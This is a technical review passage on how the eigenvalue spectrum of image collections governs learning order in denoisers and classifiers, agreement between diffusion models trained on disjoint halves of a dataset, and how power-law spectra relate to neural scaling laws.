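The 1/λ law holds for any set of eigenvalues. If the spectrum is a power law, its exponent only determines how far apart the learning times are. Wang and Pehlevan repeated the calculation for ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, where each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2η(λ + σ²), and found essentially the same behaviour. They also obtained a similar law for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

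Other assumptions mainly keep the formulas simple:

- **A mean of zero.** If the mean image is not zero, learning it interferes with learning any mode that overlaps it, and the weights can overshoot. The mean image usually overlaps most with the leading modes, so the trailing ones should be less affected.
- **Starting weights that do not mix the modes.** In the one-layer model, the weights converge at the same rates without this assumption, but the formula for generated pictures needs it. In the two-layer model, unwanted mixtures of two modes can grow at first and later fade.
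- **Unlimited pictures.** *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) contrasts Wang and Pehlevan's analysis with Merger and Goldt's, in which the number of pictures is similar to the number of dimensions. With so few pictures, the smallest sample eigenvalues are far too small, so the trailing modes would take even longer.

The assumption of separate weights for each noise level is harder to assess. A real denoiser uses one network for all noise levels, so what it learns at high noise may speed up or interfere with learning at low noise, and the linear calculation cannot show which.

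The result depends on using plain gradient descent and squared error. Newton's method, like whitening, gives every mode of a linear model the same rate. Dividing the error by the variance of each mode can also equalize the rates, as in Falck and colleagues' case.

The result also requires a model that can adjust each mode separately. A fully connected linear model can do this, and so can a full-width filter, at least for waves. A local filter cannot, and this is the most important exception for image generators. Wang and Pehlevan found hardly any ordering by variance in the standard convolutional network they trained on faces.

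A linear denoiser can only generate edgeless noise with the right covariance matrix, however long it trains. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) therefore studies a model that can also learn relationships among more than two pixels. It finds that diffusion models learn simple statistics, such as the correlations between pairs of pixels, before more complex ones. So a nonlinear network could have the right variance along every mode and still have most of its learning about edges and objects left to do.

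## Learning order observed in trained networks

The 1/λ law comes from a linear denoiser with separate weights for each noise level. Practical image generators are nonlinear and use one network for every noise level, so the law needs testing on real training runs. Wang and Pehlevan tested it with mostly standard training settings.

### Timing a mode

They computed the eigenvectors of the training pictures once. At a series of checkpoints during training, they then generated a batch of pictures and measured its variance along each eigenvector v_n:

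λ̃_n(τ) = v_nᵀ C̃(τ) v_n

Here C̃(τ) is the covariance matrix of the images generated after τ training steps. Each mode's curve starts at the variance the untrained network produces and ends near the true eigenvalue λ_n.

The emergence time is the step at which this variance first reaches the geometric mean of its starting and final values. For example, a mode whose variance starts at 0.01 and ends at 1 emerges when it reaches 0.1. Wang and Pehlevan left out modes whose variance starts within a factor of two of its target. For the rest, they fitted emergence time to a power of the eigenvalue, λ^x, with separate fits for modes that grow and modes that shrink. As in the previous section, x = −1 is the 1/λ law, and x = 0 means the eigenvalue has no effect on the order.

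This method could mislead if the generated pictures had quite different covariance eigenvectors from the training pictures. Wang and Pehlevan checked this for a fully connected network trained on faces. The covariance matrix of the pictures it generated soon became nearly diagonal in the basis of the training data's eigenvectors, so measuring along those eigenvectors misses little.

### Fully connected networks

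The first test used artificial Gaussian data with randomly oriented modes. In 256 dimensions, x was −1.08. In 512 dimensions, it was −1.05 for growing modes and −1.13 for shrinking ones. These results came from a network with many layers, nonlinear units and one set of weights for all noise levels, so none of these departures from the theory matters much here. Gaussian data are the easiest case, though, because the best possible denoiser for them is linear and a nonlinear network cannot improve on it.

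For FFHQ faces reduced to 32 pixels, the ordering was weaker: x was −0.48 for growing modes and −0.35 for shrinking ones. The outline of a face appeared early, through heavy noise, and fine detail came later. CIFAR-10, MNIST and a collection of animal faces gave similar results.

The table converts these exponents into delays for a collection with λ_n = n^(−1.3), using the value for growing modes.

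| Network | Training data | x, growing modes | x, shrinking modes | Emergence time of mode 100, relative to mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear law | Any | −1 | −1 | 400 |
| Fully connected | Gaussian, 512 dimensions | −1.05 | −1.13 | 540 |
| Fully connected | FFHQ faces | −0.48 | −0.35 | 18 |
| Convolutional U-Net | FFHQ faces | About 0 | About 0 | About 1 |

A delay of 18 instead of 400 is a large change in training time, although Wang and Pehlevan call the ordering on photographs slightly attenuated.

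The figure of 18 also requires extrapolating the fit beyond its range. Only 57 of the 3,072 modes grew, presumably the ones with the most variance, while 2,914 shrank. The remaining 101, which probably include mode 100, were too close to their targets to time. With an exponent of −0.48, mode 57 would emerge about 12 times as late as mode 1, compared with 190 times under the linear law. Among the shrinking modes, the last would emerge about four times as late as the first.

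It is unclear why photographs weaken the ordering. The starting weights are one possible cause, since they seem to have weakened the ordering in the linear calculation for wide filters. But the Gaussian tests used the same starting scheme and still gave values close to −1. Other possible causes are the photographs' mean image, relationships in the photographs that covariance does not describe, and the greater depth and width of the network trained on them. Training that same network on Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of FFHQ would help separate these explanations.

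### The U-Net exception

A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks a picture in stages and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. It is the standard network for generating images by diffusion. When Wang and Pehlevan trained one on the same faces, the pictures it generated early in training consisted of small patches of consistent colour, like the clusters of aligned magnets in an Ising model, with no facial outline.

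All the growing modes rose together, and the shrinking modes fell together somewhat later. The growing modes are the high-variance ones and reach their targets first as a group, so a rough ordering by variance remains. Within each group, a mode's eigenvalue barely predicts when it emerges.

Wang and Pehlevan attribute this to locality, because small filters couple many waves, as in the linear model. Their finding that a single local linear filter closely approximates the U-Net's denoiser early in training supports this explanation. However, their linear calculation gave an x near zero only for growing modes, and only at one filter width.

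In simpler convolutional denoisers with one to five layers, the learning order depended on the number of channels. A channel is the output of one filter across the whole image, so a network with more channels has more filters in each layer. Networks with 4 channels learned slowly and in a clear order by variance. Networks with 128 channels learned nearly all the modes at once, whatever their depth.

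This ablation shows that local filters alone do not remove the ordering, because the narrow networks have local filters too. Wang and Pehlevan note that their theory in effect describes a network with as many channels as the image, which means three for a colour image. They suggest that the ratio of network channels to image channels controls how far a network departs from the theory.

The effect of width is fairly well supported for 32-pixel faces, but the explanation for it is not. There is no derivation for wide convolutional networks, and the ablation varied only width and depth. Varying the filter size would have tested locality more directly. Very fast learning may also hide some of the order by crowding the emergence times into the first few checkpoints.

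If the channel ratio determines whether the ordering appears, it could return in newer generators. Many of these work on compressed images with 64 to 768 channels instead of three or four, which brings the ratio much closer to one. Wang and Pehlevan raised this possibility but did not test it.

### Locality in the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that trained denoisers do not get their locality from convolution. A denoiser is local if it estimates each pixel mainly from nearby ones. They found similar locality in the best linear denoiser, which has no convolution built in, and traced it to correlations between pixels.

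The shrinkage formula from the previous section shows how this can happen. The weight that the best linear denoiser gives to noisy pixel q when estimating pixel p is

W_pq = Σ_n [λ_n/(λ_n + σ²)] v_n(p) v_n(q)

At very low noise every bracket is close to 1, so the sum is close to 1 when p and q are the same pixel and close to 0 otherwise, and each pixel is estimated almost entirely from itself. As the noise grows, the trailing modes drop out of the sum and the weights spread over a neighbourhood. Lukoianov and colleagues found very different patterns in specialised collections, where they approximate the principal components. This makes sense for aligned faces, where one eye helps predict the other.

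*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) uses the same weights to build a denoiser without training a network. The denoiser estimates each pixel by averaging that pixel over the training pictures, and pictures count for more if they match the noisy one inside a mask. The mask for pixel p comes from row p of W. This denoiser came closer to a trained diffusion model's output than earlier hand-designed denoisers did.

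These findings are compatible with Wang and Pehlevan's account because they concern what a denoiser has learned by the end of training, not how it got there. A fully connected network can end up with local weights while adjusting each mode separately during training, whereas a convolutional network has to use local filters from the first step. Correlations in the data cannot by themselves explain why the convolutional network did not learn in order of variance, since the fully connected network did so on the same faces.

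### Covariance before edges in a U-Net

Covariance still matters early in a U-Net's training, even though it does not set the order of the modes. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* tested a U-Net as it learned to denoise greyscale CIFAR-10 images, comparing its error at each stage on real images and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance. The two errors were equal for about the first 1,000 steps, after which the network did better on real images. The errors followed the same sequence on CelebA.

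We would expect equal errors from a network that still behaves linearly, because a linear denoiser's squared error depends only on the mean and covariance. The result fits Wang and Pehlevan's finding that a local linear filter approximates the early U-Net. It shows only that the network is not yet using anything beyond the mean and covariance at step 1,000, not that it has learned the whole covariance matrix by then.

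The same paper explains the delay with a simplified denoiser that has to find a single hidden direction in d dimensions. The overlap a between the denoiser's weights and that direction starts at about 1/√d. If the direction shows up in the covariance, each step increases a in proportion to a. If it shows up only in relationships among four values at a time, the increase is proportional to a³. For d = 1,024, a starts at about 1/32 and a³ at about 1/33,000, so learning in the second case is very slow at first. The denoiser needs roughly d images in the first case and at least d³, or about a billion, in the second.

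The U-Net began to use higher-order statistics long before it could have seen a billion pictures, so photographs must be much easier than this worst case. One possible reason given in the paper is that the number of pictures needed to learn higher-order structure also falls to roughly d when that structure is linked to the covariances. Such links are likely in photographs because the same objects produce both the covariances and the edges.

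### Classifiers and principal components

A classifier's output is a label, so the order in which it learns could depend on which modes distinguish the classes. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, studied linear networks with several wide layers. For ordinary starting weights and small steps, they proved that early training multiplies the remaining error along mode n at each step by about

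1 − Lηλ_n

where L is the number of layers and η is the step size, up to a constant factor. Depth speeds up every mode equally, and the labels do not affect the rates. This differs from the two-layer network with very small starting weights in the previous section, whose rates depend on how strongly a mode is linked to the output. In a wide network with ordinary starting weights, a correction passes through the other layers with its size roughly unchanged, so the link has no such effect at first.

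The same pattern was then tested for in nonlinear convolutional classifiers. One hundred networks were trained on five classes of small mammals from CIFAR-100 and tested on images rebuilt from only the leading modes. With 1 or 10 modes, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the data and then fell, while with 100 or 1,000 it kept rising. The networks seem to rely on the leading modes early and add others later, though the rebuilt images are blurred and unlike anything in the training data.

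In another experiment, Hacohen and Weinshall kept the images from two classes but relabelled them so that a linear rule using only the first P modes would separate the new classes perfectly. Networks learned the labels faster with P = 10 than with P = 50, and faster with P = 50 than with P = 500. This was true even when the new labels had almost nothing to do with the original classes, so the effect doesn't depend on leading modes carrying meaningful information. But a rule based on 10 modes is also simpler than one based on 500. Comparing it with a rule based on 10 trailing modes would separate the effect of variance from that of simplicity.

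Linear and convolutional networks also seem to learn individual pictures in a similar order. For each picture, Hacohen and Weinshall calculated how often a set of networks classified it correctly over all of training. The scores from linear and convolutional networks had a correlation of 0.85. Some of this agreement probably arises because certain pictures, such as a clear picture of a cat, are easy for any model.

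Whitening is a better test of cause because it makes all the variances equal. In linear networks, it largely removed the agreement between separately trained sets of networks on which pictures are learned first. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, it halved the agreement for the fastest-learned fifth of the pictures but reduced it much less for the whole dataset. Hacohen and Weinshall conclude that variance explains only part of the learning order in nonlinear networks, mostly early in training. This fits the earlier finding in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) that networks begin by learning an essentially linear classifier.

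### Class means and covariances

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which image statistics a classifier uses at each stage of training. They trained a ResNet18 on each of several imitations of CIFAR-10 and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images throughout. The simplest useful imitation was Gaussian noise with each class's mean and covariance. Two better imitations came from image generators, the best being cifar5m, a large dataset made by a diffusion model.

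For about the first 50 training steps, the network trained on Gaussian noise was as accurate on real pictures as the one trained on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on the two generated collections matched the CIFAR-10 network for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A two-layer network, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which has no convolution, learned in a similar order. A ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet also did, which means the order does not depend on small random starting weights.

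The Gaussian stage, when means and covariances were enough to account for what the network learned, lasted 50 steps. At 128 pictures per step, that covers 6,400 pictures, about an eighth of the training set. The full run lasted 200 passes through the data, or about 78,000 steps, so the Gaussian stage took up less than 0.1% of it.

These statistics also differ from the covariance matrix of the whole collection. The Gaussian imitation has ten covariance matrices, one per class, while the overall matrix is their average plus the variation between the class means. If one class varied mainly along mode 1 and another along mode 2, the overall matrix would contain both modes but not identify which class each belonged to.

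Refinetti and colleagues worked out the early stages of learning for a single neuron that separates two classes, where the overall covariance does matter. Let m_n be the difference between the two class means along mode n. At first, the neuron's weight on each mode is proportional to m_n. If the neuron learned only from means and covariances, its weights would end up proportional to m_n/λ_n. Suppose two modes have the same m_n but variances of 1 and 0.01. Their weights start to grow at the same rate, but the second has to become 100 times as large as the first, which takes far longer, so the modes are again learned in order of variance. Higher-order statistics then move the neuron towards a better boundary than any covariance matrix could give.

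In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real pictures and tested them on altered ones. They adjusted pictures from one class just enough to give them the mean and covariance of another. An aeroplane adjusted to match frogs, for example, still looks broadly like an aeroplane but has some of the colouring and shading typical of frog pictures.

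Early in training, networks often assigned the altered images to the class whose statistics the images had been given. ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network, did so more than 40% of the time after 1,024 steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. The effect later faded, and in many cases the networks chose that class less often than chance would predict. Sensitivity to the means alone peaked earlier than sensitivity to covariances. Network size made little difference.

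The 1,024 steps here are consistent with Refinetti and colleagues' 50. Belrose and colleagues increased the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, which slows early learning. They also measured when networks respond most to low-order statistics, whereas the earlier experiment measured how long networks need only those statistics. Together the two experiments are strong evidence for this learning order in small images, because one changes the training data and the other changes the test data.

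The reason for the sequence is less settled. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that in natural data these happen to be the patterns that low-order statistics and low frequencies describe well. It also warns against confusing this sequence with what many call spectral bias, a preference for functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes. For example, a function that depends only on average brightness uses only the leading mode, but it has a high frequency in this sense if its output switches many times as brightness rises.

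### Predicting learning curves

The most complete prediction from the covariance matrix is for kernel regression, which predicts a picture's label from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures. A function called the kernel defines similarity. Very wide neural networks can behave this way too. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predicted how kernel regression's test error falls as the number of training pictures grows.

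A kernel has its own eigenvalues, which belong to functions of the picture instead of patterns of pixels. Functions with large kernel eigenvalues need fewer training pictures. Karkada and colleagues propose that these functions are close to products of the picture's mode coefficients, with small adjustments that keep them uncorrelated. For a product of k coefficients, the kernel eigenvalue is approximately

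c_k · λ_i · λ_j · …

with one eigenvalue of the pixel covariance matrix for each coefficient in the product. The constant c_k depends on the kernel and on the typical size of the pictures.

Kernel eigenvalues rank nonlinear functions along with linear ones. Suppose λ_n = n^(−1.3) and the kernel is a Gaussian as wide as the typical length of an image vector, for which c_2 is about 0.28 times c_1. The product of the coefficients on modes 1 and 10 then has a kernel eigenvalue of 0.28 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.014, in units of c_1, while the coefficient on mode 100 has an eigenvalue of only 0.0025. A kernel method would therefore need less data to learn a relationship between two leading modes than to learn a linear dependence on a trailing one.

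Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. It also worked well on real images, including ImageNet and photographs of house numbers, and gave accurate learning curves without direct computation of the kernel's eigenvalues. The covariance matrix ranks the functions by difficulty, but predictions for real tasks also require using the labels to estimate how much the target depends on each function.

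The theory covers only kernels that depend on the lengths of two image vectors and their dot product. Rearranging the pixels in the same way in every image leaves these quantities unchanged, so the method doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. Fully connected networks share this property, and Karkada and colleagues found that these networks learn the products in the predicted order on CIFAR-5M, even when their training does not behave like a kernel method. The theory does not cover convolutional networks.

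### Where the covariance predicts the order

For fully connected denoisers, the covariance matrix predicts which modes are learned first, but on photographs the 1/λ law greatly overstates the delays between modes. For U-Nets of ordinary width, the matrix does not predict the order of individual modes, so finding out what a U-Net has missed at a given checkpoint requires measuring the images it generates.

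The order in which a classifier learns depends on the labels as well as the network. A fully connected classifier should learn the functions its task requires in order of their variance. The evidence suggests that convolutional classifiers favor leading modes early in training, but none of these experiments measured an exponent comparable to Wang and Pehlevan's x. We therefore cannot yet use an image collection's eigenvalue exponent α to predict how long a convolutional classifier will take to learn a particular mode.

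## Generative models trained on separate halves of a dataset

A model that repeats its training pictures at random reproduces their covariance matrix exactly, so checking the variance along each mode can't distinguish learning a collection from copying it. One way to separate learning from copying is to train two models on different pictures from the same collection and compare what they generate. Because the models share no training pictures, anything their outputs have in common must come from the collection as a whole or from the design of the network.

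### Two models and one source of noise

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) split 80 × 80 pixel versions of CelebA faces into two sets, after removing near-duplicates so that none could appear across the two. They trained a U-Net on each set, generated images from both networks starting from the same noise, and measured how similar the images were.

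They measured similarity with cosine similarity, which multiplies two pictures value by value, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 for pictures that differ only in overall scale and, once the mean image is subtracted, close to 0 for unrelated pictures. They also compared each generated picture with the most similar one in its model's training set.

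With 1 to 100 pictures in each set, the models returned near-copies of their own training pictures, so their outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training pictures but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces that resembled no picture in either set. The result was the same with photographs of bedrooms and with a different convolutional network.

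Matching pictures from two models are informative only if the models were trained on separate sets of images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* that diffusion models trained on the same small set also generate matching pictures, because they have all memorised it.

"The same noise" also needs care, because many diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the models that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had trained. The average similarity was 0.91 when two runs shared the noise added along the way and 0.02 when they did not. The starting noise hardly mattered: with the same added noise, changing it lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89. (Some samplers add no noise after the start, and for those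 the starting noise is all there is to share.)

Emmerling and colleagues also got closely matching pictures from two models trained on only 500 butterfly photographs each. These models made only 50 passes through their data, compared with 1,000 for the face models, so training may have ended before memorisation began. That could explain why the pictures matched without a large training set.

Even with 100,000 pictures, the two models do not agree completely. In one case shown by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, they diverged about halfway through generation and produced different faces. The noise added during generation also has the most influence around that point. When Emmerling and colleagues replaced one fifth of this noise at a time, replacing the first or last fifth changed the final picture least.

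The models also differ near the end of denoising. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) repeated the experiment with 100,000 faces per set and gave both models real photographs with a little noise added. At a noise level of 0.001, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the directions in which the two models moved the picture had a similarity of only 0.55. By the shrinkage formula, a denoiser at such low noise leaves the picture almost unchanged except along the trailing modes, so the models probably disagree there. The original comparison could not have revealed this, because its sampler stops at a noise level of 0.05.

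Two models can agree and still be wrong if the design of the network forces the same error on both. Kadkhodaie and colleagues say that their test cannot detect such errors. As an extreme example, two linear denoisers trained on separate large halves of a face collection would agree almost perfectly and generate pictures that resemble faces, but both would miss everything beyond the mean and covariance.

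### How much the shared covariance explains

Linear denoisers also suggest why the agreement occurs. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, start from the picture that a fully trained linear model generates when it adds no noise along the way. If the starting noise is strong, this is approximately

x = m + Σ_k √λ_k z_k v_k

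where m is the mean image and z_k is the coefficient of the starting noise on mode k, scaled to variance 1. The only other ingredients are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Two large random halves of a collection have nearly the same mean and covariance, so the same noise leads to nearly the same picture.

Other image generators lack this fixed link between noise and picture. Zhang and colleagues found little agreement between separately trained GANs or VAEs, two older types of network that turn a random vector into a picture in one pass. Wang and colleagues point out that such a network could rotate all its random vectors and still generate the same collection of pictures. Two training runs can end up with different rotations, so the same vector can produce different pictures.

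In their main example, Wang and colleagues trained networks on two sets of 30,000 FFHQ faces, each image 32 pixels wide. The linear predictions from the two sets were almost identical, and the images the networks generated resembled those predictions. To test whether the shared statistics matter, they also sorted image collections by each image's coefficient on one principal component and split them so that the halves had different means or variances. Networks trained on these halves generated images that were much less alike.

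That is good evidence that close agreement requires the two halves to have matching means and covariances, though these leave much of the agreement unexplained. Generated images closer to the linear prediction tended to agree more between the networks trained on each half, but the correlation was only 0.24, and the networks differed from each other by much more than the linear theory predicts.

### Memorisation, convergence and recovery

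Maillard and Goldt ask what two models have learned when their outputs agree. They begin with artificial Gaussian data in d dimensions. The variance is 1 in every direction except u, where it is 1 + s. The direction u represents a hidden factor that makes many pixels vary together, and s is the strength of that factor.

Their generative model is equally simple. It computes the sample covariance matrix Ĉ from n training pictures and turns a noise vector z into the picture Ĉ^(1/2) z, which is the linear formula above with a mean of zero. (They also allow a small constant added to every eigenvalue, which the figures below leave out.) They define three measures, each between 0 and 1:

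- Memorisation, m, is the cosine similarity between a generated picture and the closest training picture, ignoring its sign and averaged over noise vectors.
- Convergence, q, is the average cosine similarity, again ignoring sign, between the pictures that two models with separate training sets generate from the same noise.
- Recovery, Q, is the size of the dot product between the top eigenvectors of the two sample covariance matrices. It is 1 if they are the same pattern and 0 if they are perpendicular.

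Memorisation fades first. If n is large but still far below d,

m ≈ √(2 ln n / n)

which is 0.30 for 100 pictures and 0.12 for 1,000, however many pixels they have. Each generated picture is a random mixture of the training pictures, so with many in the mix none of them stands out. This is the least realistic part of the model, since a U-Net trained on 100 faces can return one of them almost intact.

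The convergence q depends on the ratio n/d. It equals the square of the average of √λ̂, where the sample eigenvalues λ̂ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. With plenty of data, the eigenvalues all lie close to 1, and so does q. With little data, many are zero, which lowers q. As n/d grows, q rises smoothly, without a threshold.

Recovery does have a threshold:

Q = 0 if n/d is below 1/s², and otherwise Q = (s²n/d − 1) / [s(1 + sn/d)]

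The models start to find the direction at n/d = 1/4 when s = 2, but only at n/d = 4 when s = 0.5, which requires 16 times as many images.

| n/d | Convergence q | Recovery Q, s = 2 | Recovery Q, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

When pictures have 1,000 values and a hidden direction u of strength 0.5, two models trained on 4,000 pictures each generate outputs with a similarity of 0.94, but their top eigenvectors are unrelated to each other and to u.

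The threshold arises because sampling alone can make some directions look strong. At n/d = 4, it gives some directions a measured variance of up to (1 + 1/2)² = 2.25, although their true variance is 1. When s is 0.5, the hidden direction has a true variance of only 1.5, so it does not stand out, and chance gives each sample a different top eigenvector. With more pictures, the variances produced by chance shrink below that of the hidden direction.

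Convergence doesn't reflect any of this, because u is only one of d directions. Even at s = 2, u accounts for only 3 of the 1,002 units of variance in a picture with d = 1,000 values.

The two measures, q and Q, correspond to different kinds of error in a learned distribution. Maillard and Goldt show that q bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from above and below. This divergence is a standard measure of mismatch that here adds up errors over all directions. Once u stands out clearly, Q controls the largest error along any single direction. A model can therefore have a small total error while missing the one direction a scientist cares about. The link between q and the divergence also depends on the data being roughly Gaussian. Two models that leave out the same kind of picture can produce closely matching outputs even though both are badly wrong.

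### Why photographs seem to have no threshold

When Maillard and Goldt fitted the same linear models to CelebA, they found no threshold. Q was already high for small samples and rose smoothly with sample size.

The steepness of the spectrum accounts for this. With an exponent of 1.3, 3,072 values per picture and only 100 pictures, we can estimate from the earlier formula for mixing between sample modes that less than 4% of the first sample mode lies along all the other modes combined. Two separate samples of 100 would then give a Q of about 0.96. In the equal-variance model with s = 2, Q would stay at zero until each sample had 768 pictures.

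Two models can agree on the leading mode of a photograph collection simply because that mode has far more variance than the next one. The same would happen with any collection whose spectrum is as steep, regardless of what its pictures contain.

A steep spectrum also makes convergence easier, because cosine similarity weights each mode by its variance. With the same exponent, two models that matched perfectly on the first hundred modes and not at all on the other 2,972 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.85.

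### Comparing correlations between waves

The remedy is to remove the differences in variance before looking for a common direction. Suppose a coarse wave has variance 1, a fine one has variance 0.01, and their coefficients have a correlation of 0.6, so their covariance is 0.06. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix is about (0.998, 0.06), which is almost the coarse wave alone and would hardly change if the correlation were zero. If we first divide each coefficient by its standard deviation, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, and its top eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), which shows that the two waves vary together.

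Maillard and Goldt do this for whole images. They take the Fourier transform of every image, divide each coefficient by its standard deviation across the collection, and compute the correlation matrix of the results. Their corrected measure, Q*, is the magnitude of the dot product between the top eigenvectors from two separate sets.

In the pixel basis, dividing by the standard deviations would change little, because pixel variances are already nearly equal. A collection's own eigenvectors cannot serve as the basis either, because coefficients on them are uncorrelated by construction and the correlation matrix would be the identity.

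They tested Q* on artificial data in which the variances follow a power law and a hidden factor of strength 1 links the coefficients. Q again rose early and smoothly, but Q* jumped at around n/d = 1, the threshold predicted by the equal-variance formula.

On CelebA, Q* also stayed low and then rose sharply as the sets grew. Maillard and Goldt plot it against the number of pictures divided by the picture's width, so the position of the jump is not directly comparable with n/d. For pictures 64 pixels wide, for example, a ratio of 1 corresponds to an n/d of only 1/64, and a threshold there would require a strength of 8.

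The jump appears in diffusion models too. U-Nets were trained on separate subsets of CelebA, with four runs at each size. In the pictures they generated, Q* rose sharply, while Q was uninformative. The same was true of pictures from Kadkhodaie and colleagues' models, which use a different U-Net and a different sampler.

It is less certain what the corrected measure detects. Different waves are uncorrelated in a stationary collection, so Q* responds to departures from stationarity. Aligned faces are an obvious source of these, because having eyes and mouths always in the same place correlates many waves. But Maillard and Goldt also found a sharp transition in ImageNet patches cut from random positions, which should be close to stationary.

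The patch borders may be responsible. The Fourier transform adds a false edge where opposite borders meet, which is in the same place in every patch and contributes to many waves at once. In a row whose brightness follows a random walk, this edge alone gives the coefficients of any two waves (other than the uniform one) a correlation of magnitude 0.5. The correlation in photographs may not come close to that value, but the effect could produce a shared direction unrelated to what the patches show. A simple test would be to fade each patch to its average towards the borders before the transform.

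### Scrambling the phases

Maillard and Goldt checked that Q* does not simply respond to the power law. They shifted every wave in every CelebA picture by an independent random phase. This keeps the strength of each wave, and therefore the power spectrum, but removes the correlations between waves, so the faces disappear.

Linear models fitted to the scrambled pictures had the same q and Q as before, while Q* stayed close to zero regardless of the number of pictures. The artificial data behaved the same way when the hidden factor was removed but the power law was kept.

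Two linear models can therefore generate matching pictures, and agree on the leading eigenvector, even when the collection contains no faces. The power spectrum alone would produce high values of q and Q on real photographs, so high values are not evidence that a model has learned what organises the pictures. This weakens the case for using agreement between halves as a general test of learning, though agreement remains a good test of whether a model has memorised its training set.

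The phase-scrambling control cannot show whether the borders contribute to Q*, because scrambling the phases also removes the artificial edge. A low Q* on scrambled pictures shows that Q* depends on correlations between waves, but these could come from faces, borders or both.

### Beyond one direction and Gaussian data

The exact threshold applies to Gaussian data with one strong direction. Having several such directions changes little if their number stays small as d grows. This fits Maillard and Goldt's finding that the Fourier correlation matrix of photographs has a few eigenvalues well above the rest.

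The Gaussian assumption is more restrictive. When the models are linear, the three quantities that involve two models (q, Q and Q*) depend only on covariances. An edge that appears at random positions adds nothing to the covariance between different waves, so even a high Q* would not show that a model had learned to draw edges.

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) studies data with one direction that stands out in the covariance matrix and a second that does not. If the coefficients on the two directions are uncorrelated but statistically dependent in a suitable way, a nonlinear method can begin to find both at the n/d where the first emerges as an eigenvector. If the coefficients are independent, that method fails to find the second direction at any fixed n/d. Recovering a leading direction can therefore help find structure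 that the covariance misses, but only when the two are dependent.

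## What the tail of the spectrum costs a model

A model of limited size has to leave some modes out. Leaving out the trailing modes loses the least variance per mode, but the loss can add up because a power-law spectrum has so many of them. If CIFAR-10's spectrum followed λ_n = n^(−1.3) all the way down, mode 100 would have only 1/400 of the variance of mode 1, but modes 101 to 3,072 together would have more than half as much variance as mode 1. The real total is smaller because the measured spectra steepen towards the end.

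### The variance left over

Suppose a model keeps the first N modes of a spectrum λ_n = c · n^(−α). The variance it leaves out is

R(N) = Σ_{n>N} c n^(−α) ≈ c ∫_N^∞ x^(−α) dx = c N^(−(α−1)) / (α − 1)

This holds for α above 1. Dividing by λ_N shows why the weak modes matter together:

R(N) / λ_N ≈ N / (α − 1)

In a power-law spectrum with α = 1.3, the modes after mode 10 hold about 33 times the variance of mode 10, and the modes after mode 100 hold about 333 times the variance of mode 100. In an exponential spectrum where each mode has 5% less variance than the one before, the modes after any given mode hold 19 times its variance.

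Because the remainder shrinks as N^(−(α−1)), small differences in α matter a lot.

| α | Share of the remainder removed by doubling N | Increase in N needed to halve the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% | 1,024 times |
| 1.3 | 19% | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| 2 | 50% | 2 times |

These figures assume that the power law continues forever. If it stops at mode 3,072, going from 100 modes to 200 removes 29% of the remainder at α = 1.3, because the tail is smaller to begin with. At α = 1 the infinite sum diverges. With a finite number of modes d, of which the model keeps the first N, the remainder is about c · ln(d/N), so it depends on d as much as on N.

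### From the tail to scaling laws

Neural scaling laws are the finding that a network's test loss falls roughly as a power of its number of parameters or training examples, until there are too few of the other. The best-known measurements come from large language models. Maloney and colleagues explain the pattern with a model simple enough to solve.

Their data are Gaussian, with M uncorrelated coordinates whose variances follow a power law. The target is a sum of all M coordinates, with random weights that are equally large on average. The model is a linear rule fitted to T examples, and its only inputs are N random mixtures of the coordinates, called features. M is much larger than N or T.

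Maloney and colleagues derived the loss for a learner without any penalty on large weights. For a learner with the best penalty, they found that a simpler formula matches their simulations:

L(N, T) = L₀ (1/N + 1/T)^(α−1)

where L₀ is a constant. With unlimited examples, the loss falls as N^(−(α−1)), just like the variance left over, because the loss comes from the variance that the features miss. Random features are less efficient than the leading modes. At α = 1.3, the solution implies that N of them miss about 1.6 times as much variance as the first N modes would, but the exponent is the same. Having too few examples has the same effect as having too few features, since T examples can reveal at most T directions.

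The formula also produces the plateau seen in real networks. If N and T are equal and α is 1.3, doubling both removes 19% of the loss, while doubling only one removes 8%. Even unlimited data would remove only 19% if the number of features stayed fixed, no more than doubling both does.

Without the penalty, the loss rises sharply when N is close to T, because the learner is then just flexible enough to fit the chance features of its sample.

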